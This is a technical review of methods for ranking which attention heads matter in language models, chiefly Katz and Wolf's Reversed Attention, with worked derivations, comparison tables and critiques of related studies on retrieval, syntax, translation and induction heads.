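Consider one row of a head's attention map, with weights A₁ to Aₙ on tokens whose value vectors are v₁ to vₙ. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at that position. The output is the sum of the terms AⱼvⱼW_O, so a small increase in Aⱼ alone would change the loss at the rate

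ẽⱼ = δ·(vⱼW_O).

This is the error signal projected on the values. If ẽⱼ is negative, reading more from token j would lower the loss.

But the weights can't change one at a time, because they have to add up to 1. Raising token j's score before the softmax raises Aⱼ at the rate Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ) and lowers every other weight Aₖ at the rate AⱼAₖ. The combined effect on the loss is

Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)ẽⱼ − (the sum over all other tokens k of AⱼAₖẽₖ) = Aⱼ(ẽⱼ − ẽ·A).

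Here ẽ·A is the average error signal, weighted by attention. Each score is a dot product divided by the square root of the query length, which Katz and Wolf write as d/h (the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads in a layer). For the dot products themselves, the gradient of the whole row is therefore

r = A ⊙ (ẽ − (ẽ·A)1)·√(h/d),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and 1 is a vector of ones. In GPT-2 small, the last factor is √(12/768), or 1/8.

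Suppose A = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and ẽ = (0, −1, 0), so only the second token has useful information. The weighted average is −0.2, and subtracting it from ẽ gives (0.2, −0.8, 0.2). Multiplying by A gives (0.14, −0.16, 0.02) before scaling. The negative entry means that a higher score for the second token would lower the loss. The other two tokens do no harm themselves, but their entries are positive because attending to them takes weight away from the second. As a check, raising the second token's score by 0.1 increases its weight from 0.200 to 0.216, which lowers the loss by about 0.016.

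Katz and Wolf give an example from GPT2-xl, using the prompt about Italy and France. With "Paris" as the target, one head's Reversed Attention was negative for "France" and positive for "Italy". With "Rome" as the target, the signs flipped. The ordinary attention map was identical in both cases, since it doesn't depend on the target. Katz and Wolf write in one passage that positive entries draw a query and key together, but the formula and these examples show that negative entries do.

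The ranking uses the norm of each head's map, averaged over a set of examples, so the signs don't affect it. Each example takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as a gradient estimate of zero ablation.

In a separate test, Katz and Wolf averaged the Reversed Attention maps over training examples and added a scaled copy to each head's forward attention map on new prompts. On a task that asks for a word with a capital letter, this raised GPT2-xl's accuracy from 0 to 94 per cent without any worked examples. Adding averaged forward maps instead left accuracy at 0. The Reversed Attention maps therefore contain usable information about where the heads should attend. However, the method needs prompts of the same length and format, and Katz and Wolf present it as a proof of concept.

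### Sensitivity and contribution

Several limits of the ranking can be derived from the formula, without experiments. Every row of Reversed Attention sums to zero, as 0.14 − 0.16 + 0.02 does in the example, because adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The map can therefore show that a head should read from one token instead of another, but not that the whole head is useful.

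The sizes of the entries in a row, ignoring signs and scaling, add up to

the sum over j of Aⱼ|ẽⱼ − ẽ·A|.

This is the spread of the error signal around its average. The gradient estimate of the change in loss from removing the head is −ẽ·A, which depends on the average itself. Reversed Attention therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to where a head attends, while ablation measures what the head contributes. The table compares the two measures for four invented heads, using one row of each map and omitting the scaling.

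| Where the head reads | A | ẽ | Forward norm | Reversed Attention norm | Estimated rise in loss without the head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly the wrong token | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0, −1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| Almost only the right token | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (−5, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.12 | 4.9 |
| Three equally useful tokens | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (−2, −2, −2) | 0.58 | 0 | 2.0 |
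| The first token, idly | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The head that reads the right token has a smaller Reversed Attention norm than the head that mostly reads the wrong token, even though removing the first would do more than 20 times as much damage. If the first head put all its weight on the right token, its norm would be zero. The head that reads three equally useful tokens also scores zero, because moving its attention between them makes no difference. The forward norm has the opposite fault of overrating an unimportant head. It gives the idle head the highest score, slightly above that of the most important head.

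If there are only two tokens and the first has attention weight w, the first entry of r is w(1 − w)(ẽ₁ − ẽ₂) before scaling. The factor w(1 − w) is the softmax slope, which also caused errors in attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues' correction for those errors requires a second prompt, but Reversed Attention uses only one.

Averaging over prompts introduces another distortion if the loss is the usual negative log probability of the right answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to that answer's logit is the answer's probability minus 1. It is −0.5 when the model gives the right answer a probability of 50 per cent and −0.01 at 99 per cent. Other things being equal, a prompt at 50 per cent counts about 50 times as much as one at 99 per cent, so the ranking mostly reflects prompts on which the model is unsure or wrong.

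Low ranks may also mean little, because the order below the first few heads may depend on very small differences. In GPT-2 small, Katz and Wolf found large Reversed Attention norms in only a few heads, with no apparent relation to the forward norms. In OPT-350m, the attention-sink head ranked 11th of 384 heads, although its Reversed Attention map looked blank on the colour scale used for the top head.

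The blind spot matters more for some behaviours than for others. GPT-2 small's name movers give the right name an average weight of 0.58, where the softmax is close to its most responsive, so Reversed Attention should detect them. Induction heads on repeated text are more likely to be missed. At each position in the second copy, a head with a perfect induction score of 1 puts all its attention on a single token, so its Reversed Attention is zero in those rows.

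## Tests that compare rankings of heads

The formula shows where Reversed Attention can go wrong, but not how often it does so in a real model. To test this, Katz and Wolf compare rankings of heads using what they call a perturbation test. They first set the output of every head to zero. Then they restore the heads in ranked order, starting with the one ranked most important, and measure the model's accuracy along the way, which recovers earlier when the ranking is good.

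The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the share of heads restored. The table gives invented accuracies at five equal steps for two rankings of the same heads.

| Heads restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Ranking B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

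Each step adds a strip 0.2 wide, and its height is the average of the accuracies at its two ends. The first strip for ranking A has an area of 0.2 × (0 + 0.50)/2, or 0.05. The other four have areas of 0.12, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.16, for a total of 0.64.

Both curves end at 0.80 because the full model is the same whatever the order. Halving the model's accuracy at every point would reduce the AUCs to 0.32 and 0.10, and the gap between them from 0.44 to 0.22, although the rankings would be no worse. AUCs are therefore comparable only within one model and one task.

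An AUC can also exceed the full model's accuracy. Without examples, Llama-2-7B capitalised words correctly 40 per cent of the time, yet one ranking had an AUC of 0.52, so the model must have been more accurate with some of its heads still missing.

### Four models and 21 tasks

Katz and Wolf used 21 simple tasks. In 15 of them, the model has to infer the task from worked examples, such as pairs of countries and capitals, and it was given 0, 1, 5 or 10 examples. The other six use plain English prompts, such as "The capital city of Sierra Leone is". Katz and Wolf computed each ranking from 25 examples and tested it on a held-out third of the data.

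They compared Reversed Attention with the forward attention norm, a random order, layer order, and two versions of causal mediation. The first version scores a head by the effect of setting its output to zero in the intact model. The second uses the code behind the function-vector score, which substitutes a head's average output. They also tested each ranking backwards to check that its lowest-ranked heads were less useful.

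In their main results for GPT2-xl, on countries and capitals with five examples, the AUC was 0.19 for a random order, 0.07 for the forward norm, 0.40 for mediation and 0.42 for Reversed Attention. The next table, from their full results, covers the same task with ten examples in all four models.

| Order of restoring heads | GPT2-xl | OPT-1.3B | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
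| Random | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| First layer to last | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Last layer to first | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Forward norm, largest first | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Forward norm, smallest first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Mediation by mean outputs (better direction) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Mediation by zeroing | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Reversed Attention, largest first | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
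| Reversed Attention, smallest first | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Reversed Attention clearly identifies heads that matter, because its ranking beats a random order in every model and the same ranking reversed always scores near the bottom. It also takes far less computation than mediation. But how its ranking compares with mediation's is less certain than the five-example result suggests. Going from five examples to ten raised mediation's AUC in GPT2-xl from 0.40 to 0.55 and left Reversed Attention's almost unchanged. Each ranking is based on 25 examples and the published tables give no margins of error, so a lead of 0.02 is very weak evidence that one method is better.

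### What the main comparison leaves out

In the main results, "mediation" refers to the version that zeroes each head. The version that uses mean outputs did far worse in GPT2-xl, with an AUC of 0.05 on the five-example task, which is below random. This is weak evidence that mean outputs are a bad choice in general, because the test itself silences heads by zeroing them and so probably favours a ranking that measured the effect of zeroing. The function-vector method also looks for heads that carry the task, and those may be of little use until the heads that do more routine work are restored. In Llama-2-7B, where zeroing did badly, mean outputs did better.

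Ranking heads by forward norm works better when the order is reversed. In GPT2-xl with five examples, restoring the heads with the largest norms first gave 0.07, while restoring those with the smallest norms first gave 0.24, as expected if many heads with large norms attend mostly to the first token and do little else. The reversed ranking requires no backward pass and no knowledge of the right answer. In Llama-2-7B, it even beat Reversed Attention, by 0.58 to 0.56 on the five-example task and by 0.58 to 0.43 on the plain-English version without examples.

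Restoring the last layers first, without looking at individual heads, scored 0.30 in GPT2-xl with five examples, about halfway between the random order and Reversed Attention. This is likely because a late head can write almost directly to the logits, whereas restoring an early head, such as the earlier head of an induction pair, often has no effect until the later heads that read its output are restored too. Reversed Attention beats the last-to-first order in all four columns of the table, so it does more than pick out late layers. It is hard to tell how much more without a control that keeps the number of heads from each layer and shuffles the heads within layers, as Huang's matched sets did.

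Importance in this test also means usefulness in a model that has lost the other heads. If two heads are redundant, the first to be restored gets all the credit, whereas a one-head sweep credits neither. Neither result is wrong, but a ranking that does well in one test may not do well in the other.

The comparison also lacks an obvious competitor, the gradient estimate of zero ablation, which takes no more computation than Reversed Attention. Katz and Wolf acknowledge that other gradient-based methods might do as well or better, and say they aimed to show that Reversed Attention is meaningful, not to propose the best way of locating components.

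### Does Reversed Attention do better in larger models?

According to Katz and Wolf, Reversed Attention is more dominant in larger models such as Llama-2-7B. The table below, counted from their results, gives the number of tasks on which it had a higher AUC than mediation by zeroing.

| Model | Parameters | Tasks with ten examples (of 15) | Plain-English tasks without examples (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
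| GPT2-xl | 1.5 billion | 8 (2 ties) | 0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 13 | 1 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 12 | 1 (1 tie) |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 15 | 5 |

Reversed Attention has the most wins in the largest model, but with examples it has one more win in OPT-1.3B, the smallest, than in GPT-J, which is more than four times as large. GPT-J and Llama-2-7B are nearly the same size, so something other than the number of parameters must explain the large differences between their results. Reversed Attention won one of the plain-English tasks in GPT-J and five in Llama-2-7B. On forming the past tense with ten examples, mediation scored 0.82 to Reversed Attention's 0.69 in GPT-J, but 0.36 to 0.75 in Llama-2-7B.

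In Llama-2-7B, much of the gap comes from mediation's poor results. With ten examples, mediation did worse than a random order on at least eight of the 15 tasks. On capitalising words, it scored 0.14, against 0.36 for the random order and 0.76 for Reversed Attention. Katz and Wolf don't explain why. The cause could be something about the Llama design, a ranking too noisy to trust after 25 examples, or a problem with zeroing heads in that model.

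Katz and Wolf point to another possible explanation, the model's accuracy. They report that mediation tends to do better when the model can't do the task, and Reversed Attention when it can. GPT2-xl allows a comparison at a fixed model size, since adding examples raises its accuracy. The accuracies below come from their separate experiment on adding attention maps, which used prompts of equal length.

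| GPT2-xl task | Examples | Model's accuracy | Mediation by zeroing | Reversed Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next item in a series | 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Next item in a series | 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Next item in a series | 10 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Middle of three words | 1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Middle of three words | 5 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Middle of three words | 10 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

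The leading method changes on both tasks even though the model stays the same. Accuracy can't fully explain the change either, because mediation still led on the second task when GPT2-xl was already right 81 per cent of the time. The number of examples may itself matter, for instance because more examples give the heads more positions to attend to.

The sign of a head's effect may partly explain the pattern at low accuracy. Mediation by zeroing distinguishes heads that help from heads that hurt, and can restore the harmful ones last. The norm of Reversed Attention does not show the sign, so ranking by it may restore both kinds early. Harmful heads should matter most when the model tends towards a wrong answer, as Llama-2-7B did when capitalising words without examples. On that task, mediation scored an AUC of 0.52 and Reversed Attention scored 0.16.

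Size, family and accuracy all vary together across these four models, and each model is the only one from its family. A clean test would need:

1. Several sizes from one family, such as Pythia or Qwen2.5, with the same prompts.
2. Tasks that every size can do about equally well, or at least AUCs divided by the full model's accuracy.
3. Repeated draws of the examples used for ranking, so that one can tell a real lead from noise.
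4. Both versions of mediation, the plain gradient estimate and an order shuffled within layers.
5. A second contest that removes top-ranked heads from the intact model.

Without these, the results support the more modest claim that Reversed Attention gives a competitive ranking of heads and takes little compute on simple tasks that the model can do.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

Most later comparisons work in the opposite direction from the perturbation test. They remove the top-ranked heads from an intact model and check which ranking's heads do the most damage when removed. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) does this with heads that fetch information from a long text. Its starting point is that Wu and colleagues' retrieval score rewards only exact copying. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to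 the Eiffel Tower, and the model must work out her name from a description of the place. The retrieval score would miss a useful head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki".

The alternative, logit-contribution scoring, multiplies how much a head reads from a position by how much the resulting output favours the right answer. If a is the attention weight on position j, v the value vector there and u the unembedding vector of the answer token, the contribution is

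φⱼ = aⱼ × u·(vⱼW_O).

In the researchers' illustration, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on the landmark but writes nothing in the direction of the answer, so its φ is about 0. Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 there but has a φ of 1.3. The first head would rank higher by attention, but the second ranks higher by logit contribution.

To get a head's score, they add up φ over the sentence that contains the answer (the needle) and subtract what a stretch of the same length contributes on average elsewhere in the text:

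score = (sum of φ in the needle) − (needle length / length of the rest) × (sum of φ in the rest).

The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer regardless of the input, such as heads that boost common words. The score is an average over the steps at which the model produces a correct answer token. Each trial takes one forward pass.

The comparison covered six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. The questions came from NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the answer shares few or no words with the needle. To disable a head, Gema and colleagues replaced its query with an average query, which contained no information specific to the prompt. This method can disable a single head even when several heads share keys and values. They measured the damage on 800 held-out trials with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1.

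| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | Top 5 | Top 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit-contribution scoring | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score, from literal needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, from NoLiMa needles | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The intact model scored 0.401, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the 50 heads with the highest logit contributions brought five of the six models close to zero. Qwen3-32B fell to 0.077.

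The two scores differ in what they measure at each position, and the retrieval score also has no such subtraction. Gema and colleagues therefore also tested a version of their score that keeps the subtraction but replaces φ with the attention weight alone. With 50 heads disabled in Qwen3-8B, this version reached 0.148, compared with 0.337 for the retrieval score on the same kind of prompt. The better comparison between positions thus accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement, and measuring what the head writes accounts for the rest.

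The attention-only version was also clearly worse on Qwen3-32B (0.346 against 0.077) and on Gemma-3-12B, but about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. It was better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads brought ROUGE-L down to 0.118 with the attention-only ranking and only to 0.369 with logit-contribution scoring. One possible cause is that φ counts only a head's direct contribution to the logits, not its effects through later heads. Whatever the cause, it doesn't apply to the whole Gemma-3 family, since logit-contribution scoring did better on Gemma-3-12B. The results don't follow model size within Qwen3 either, since only the middle model, Qwen3-14B, shows no clear difference.

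This contest could be called circular, because the method picks heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing them is bound to lower it. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which did no harm. They argue that these heads contribute just as much to the answer but from the wrong parts of the text. This control is weaker than it looks, because the formula also gives a negative score to a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, and removing such a head probably wouldn't hurt.

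Their other controls are more convincing. Disabling the chosen heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy on two benchmarks not used to choose the heads. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model combines facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it tracks objects through a story. But across both benchmarks and all six models, disabling the heads chosen by logit-contribution scoring did the most damage in only six of the 12 cases. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the older retrieval score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

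A set of heads can outperform other sets even if the heads within it are ranked incorrectly. Gema and colleagues compared their top ten heads with the top ten from activation patching, and the lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They advise treating their selection as collectively important, not as a list of individually important heads.

### Heads that follow grammar

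Researchers can use attention maps to find useful heads if they look for the right pattern. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) chose heads by how well their attention follows the grammar of a sentence. In "He sat on the chair", a standard grammatical analysis links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", so "sat" and "on" are connected by a two-step path but not directly. For each head, the researchers counted how often the largest attention weight connected two words with a given relation, for both single links and two-step paths.

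They then flattened the attention of the top 10 per cent of heads for each kind. A flattened head keeps its usual weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens it can attend to. They kept the first token's weight because disturbing the attention sink could do damage unrelated to grammar. The table gives the fall in GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in percentage points, on BLiMP and LAMBADA. BLiMP tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

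| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% for the single link ("sat" to "chair") | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the two-step path ("sat" to "on") | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these drops were larger than those from random sets of the same size. The combined set had the largest effect, as expected, because it contains more heads than either of the others. Sashida and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3 8B, however, the difference from random heads was smaller on LAMBADA and disappeared for parataxis, a loose link between clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing". The single-link and two-step rankings were also less correlated in Llama 3 8B (0.374) than in GPT-2 XL (0.639) or Qwen3-8B (0.555).

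It is less certain that the damage comes from losing grammar. The top heads in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B cluster in the shallower layers, while the random sets could come from any layer, and Huang's results show that losing early heads can do a lot of damage. The two words at the ends of a two-step path are also often neighbours. When Sashida and colleagues excluded neighbouring words, the best match for the "sat" to "on" path in GPT-2 XL fell from 0.711 to 0.566. The match is still good, so some heads track the relation between words that are not adjacent. But Sashida and colleagues appear to have included neighbouring words when they chose which heads to flatten, so some of those heads may simply attend to the previous token, which is useful for much more than grammar.

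### High attention with no effect

A study of translation shows why finding a head that attends to the right word isn't enough. To translate "it" into German, a model has to know the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help with such choices in four models (EuroLLM 1.7B and 9B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B). They forced a head to put 99 per cent of its attention on a chosen word, such as the noun, rather than removing the head, and checked whether the model picked the right translation more often.

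A head's average attention to the relevant word was a poor predictor of this effect. Many heads that already attended strongly to it brought no improvement when forced to attend more. Such heads might have had no room to improve, so Maka and colleagues took two of them in EuroLLM 1.7B and varied their attention between 1 and 99 per cent. Lowering it to almost nothing didn't significantly reduce accuracy. So the model can do without these heads, perhaps because other heads read the same information.

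Selecting heads by average attention also overstated how much the target languages have in common. For choices that depend on gender, the heads selected this way overlapped a great deal between languages, while those selected by their effect on accuracy overlapped much less.

Forcing every head to attend to every relevant word takes thousands of runs, so Maka and colleagues tried to predict the results from gradients with respect to the attention weights. This makes their study a useful comparison for Reversed Attention, which comes from the same backward pass. They compared several losses by average precision, which is 1 if all the useful combinations of head and word come at the top of the list. The ordinary loss is the negative log probability of the right word. The best one overall was a margin loss, which is zero unless the model prefers a wrong candidate:

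loss = max(0, P(best wrong word) − P(right word)).

| Model and task | Ordinary loss | Margin loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, German pronouns | 0.005 | 0.536 |
| EuroLLM 9B, German pronouns | 0.001 | 0.561 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German pronouns | 0.020 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, German auxiliary verbs | 0.356 | 0.483 |
| Gemma 3 1B, German pronouns | 0.036 | 0.451 |

With the ordinary loss, the gradients were nearly useless for pronouns. A plausible explanation is that raising the probability of every pronoun lowers this loss without helping the model choose between them. This is also a reason to use the logit difference in activation patching.

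Maka and colleagues took gradients after the softmax, kept their signs and tried to predict improvements from extra attention. The perturbation test instead measures how well a few restored heads can do the task, so these figures don't show that Reversed Attention fails. They do suggest that a Reversed Attention ranking could change a good deal with the choice of loss, which would be easy to check.

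They also found that the gradient for a single sentence often changed sign as they raised a head's attention, while the average over many sentences was much more regular. A ranking computed from a few prompts may therefore be unreliable even with a good loss.

The best loss also depends on how accurate the model already is on the task. EuroLLM 1.7B was right 99.9 per cent of the time on the indirect-object task, so the margin loss would have been zero on almost every prompt. Maka and colleagues instead used the difference in log probability between the two names, and reached an average precision of 0.65. The top 3 per cent of combinations on their list included every one that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60.

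## Studies across model sizes

Katz and Wolf's claim that Reversed Attention is more dominant in larger models is about its lead over another ranking. That is only one way in which a method could work better as models grow. The phrase can mean that:

1. the heads it selects agree more closely with a known correct answer,
2. removing those heads does more damage, relative to removing matched random heads,
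3. fewer heads are enough to account for the behaviour, or
4. its ranking beats a rival ranking by a wider margin.

A study can support one of these claims and contradict another. If a behaviour spreads across more heads in larger models, a good method would find all of them and produce a longer list. A ranking can also extend its lead only because its rival got worse. None of the studies below has a known answer to check its results against, so they measure relative damage, the number of heads needed and the lead of one ranking over another.

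### Induction heads and FV heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads in each model by induction score, computed from attention maps, and by FV score, computed by patching. They compared the damage from perturbing the top heads in each ranking, both between the two rankings and against random heads. They used 12 models: seven sizes of Pythia from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B.

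They called the top 2 per cent of each ranking the induction heads and the FV heads. The two sets had no head in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, where 2 per cent of the 48 heads is a single head, compared with about 20 in Llama 2 7B. The two scores were still related. In most models, the FV heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high by FV score.

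Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the heads by mean ablation and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task with ten worked examples in each. They computed the FV scores for this experiment on 26 other tasks, so the FV heads had no advantage from having been chosen on the test tasks. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the difference was larger in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did.

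Some of that damage could have come from heads that score highly on both measures, so the researchers repeated the experiment with exclusion. When they removed FV heads, they skipped any head in the top 2 per cent by induction score, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing the remaining FV heads still lowered accuracy a great deal. The gap between the two again widened with model size. In Pythia-70M, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

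Exclusion doesn't fully separate the two kinds of head, because it covers only the top 2 per cent. When the researchers remove a tenth or more of the model's heads, a head that ranks in the top 10 per cent on both measures can still appear in both sets. This overlap would make the effects of the two ablations more similar, so it can't explain why they differ.

The order reversed when Yin and Steinhardt switched to the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues had used this measure for in-context learning, and Yin and Steinhardt computed it on 10,000 ordinary texts. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did, although this difference shrank with size. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head did not have much more effect than removing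 random heads. The earlier case for induction heads and the newer case for FV heads therefore rest largely on different definitions of in-context learning.

### A failing score or a change of mechanism

The two rankings measure different things (copying and carrying a task) and use different methods, so the widening gap does not necessarily mean that attention-based scores fail in larger models. The FV score is also much closer to the test, since both depend on the model's answers to few-shot prompts. Using different tasks for the score and the test removes only part of this advantage.

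Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the mechanisms themselves change in importance, and several of their results support this. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, so the larger models still had heads with the copying pattern. Those heads still affected the token-loss difference more than FV heads did. The heads identified by attention score therefore had a distinctive effect, but few-shot accuracy didn't depend on it.

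Heads also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and strong FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the final FV heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their FV scores rose. None of the final induction heads had a high FV score earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex FV mechanism. They also consider whether FV heads combine induction with something else, but this is hard to reconcile with the substantial damage done by removing FV heads with low induction scores. Neither account explains why the balance depends on model size, since all the Pythia models trained for the same number of steps.

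The attention score may also get worse as models grow. The heads it selects had a smaller lead on the token-loss difference in larger models, which would happen if more heads attended in the induction pattern without writing anything useful. To test this, researchers would have to keep the mechanism fixed and vary only the method, for example by ranking heads for copying by attention and by patching, then comparing the two rankings at each model size.

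The FV scores don't follow size either. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, and low in both Pythia-70M and Llama 2 7B, so a larger gap after ablation doesn't mean a larger patching score. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that head width matters. Heads in Pythia 1B output 256 numbers and those in Pythia 1.4B output 128, compared with 64 in GPT-2 models of similar size.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

An earlier study by Vig and colleagues compared how many heads a behaviour needs in models of different sizes. It measured gender bias in five GPT-2 models, including a small distilled version. The table gives the total effect of swapping "she" and "he" in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either of two people. A total effect of 1 means the swap doubled the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities.

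| Model | Parameters | WinoBias | Winogender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT2-distil | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| GPT2-large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.6 billion | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The effect mostly grows with size, but these figures measure the models' behaviour, not how well the method finds the heads that matter. They also exclude sentences on which the swap had a negative or very small positive effect, so the sentences used differ from model to model. Across all 160 WinoBias sentences, the effect was smaller but still mostly grew with size, from 0.12 in GPT-2 small to 0.66 in GPT2-xl.

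A larger total effect can make individual heads easier to detect, because there is more effect to divide among them. Vig and colleagues found that a small number of heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest at every model size they tested. This doesn't show that fewer heads are needed as models grow.

One kind of head also stayed at a fairly stable relative depth across model sizes. In an example sentence about a nurse and a farmer, the heads that attended directly to the stereotypical person were in layer 5 of 12 in GPT-2 small, layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, and layers 15 and 16 of 36 in GPT-2 large, all about two-fifths of the way through. In GPT-2 XL, the comparable heads were at a slightly earlier relative depth, in layers 16 and 17 of 48, and attended mainly to the word after the person.

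Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of changing all the heads at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent, depending on the model, so testing heads one at a time gave a reasonable account of their total effect on this behaviour at every size. Interactions between particular heads could still cancel out in the sum, and Yan and colleagues found such interactions in GPT-2 small.

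### Circuits in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit found in a small model also describes a larger one. They studied Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four tasks, which were identifying the indirect object, choosing a pronoun for a named person, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

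Each circuit was found with a gradient estimate like attribution patching, but one that scored the connections between components instead of the components themselves. The next step was to look for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Larger models tended to need more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.90 for the years task, 0.72 for indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.60 for pronouns.

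These correlations rest on only the six Pythia sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Only the result for years does. The counts include MLPs as well as heads, and two of the tasks depend mostly on MLPs. The evidence here weakly suggests that fewer heads are not enough in larger models. A longer list can still be a smaller share of the model, since Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads and Pythia-70M has 48.

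The components' functions were more consistent across model sizes than their number. Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M and divided it into three steps. Induction heads detect the repeated name, other heads pass this information on, and name movers and copy-suppression heads determine the answer. For each step, they compared the damage from disrupting its heads with the damage from disrupting every component that could have had the same effect. The ratio was generally above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the last step. Unlike the 160M circuit, the larger models' circuits also included heads that detect duplicate tokens.

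The individual heads were less stable than the steps. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance didn't drop. Larger models generally kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next. A list of important heads may therefore go out of date more slowly in a larger model, although Tigges and colleagues also saw large changes in the pronoun circuit late in training.

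Unlike in most other studies, all the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance on these tasks, so the larger circuits can't simply reflect better performance. But the tasks are very easy. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of mechanisms and show different trends.

### Induction heads trained on purpose

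Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained only on natural text. Three others were also trained on short sequences of random tokens, followed by the same sequence again for one model, its reverse for another, and a mixture of the two for the third. All four models of a given size used the same amount of computation, but larger models used more, so comparisons between sizes are not matched for computation.

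Sabry and Belz zeroed the head with the highest induction score in every layer and compared the damage with that from zeroing one random head per layer instead. They call the high-scoring heads the top 2 per cent in each layer, but no layer has more than 24 heads, so the rule always selects one. The table shows the change in accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, as a percentage of each model's normal accuracy, for the models trained on natural text. The shares of heads and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

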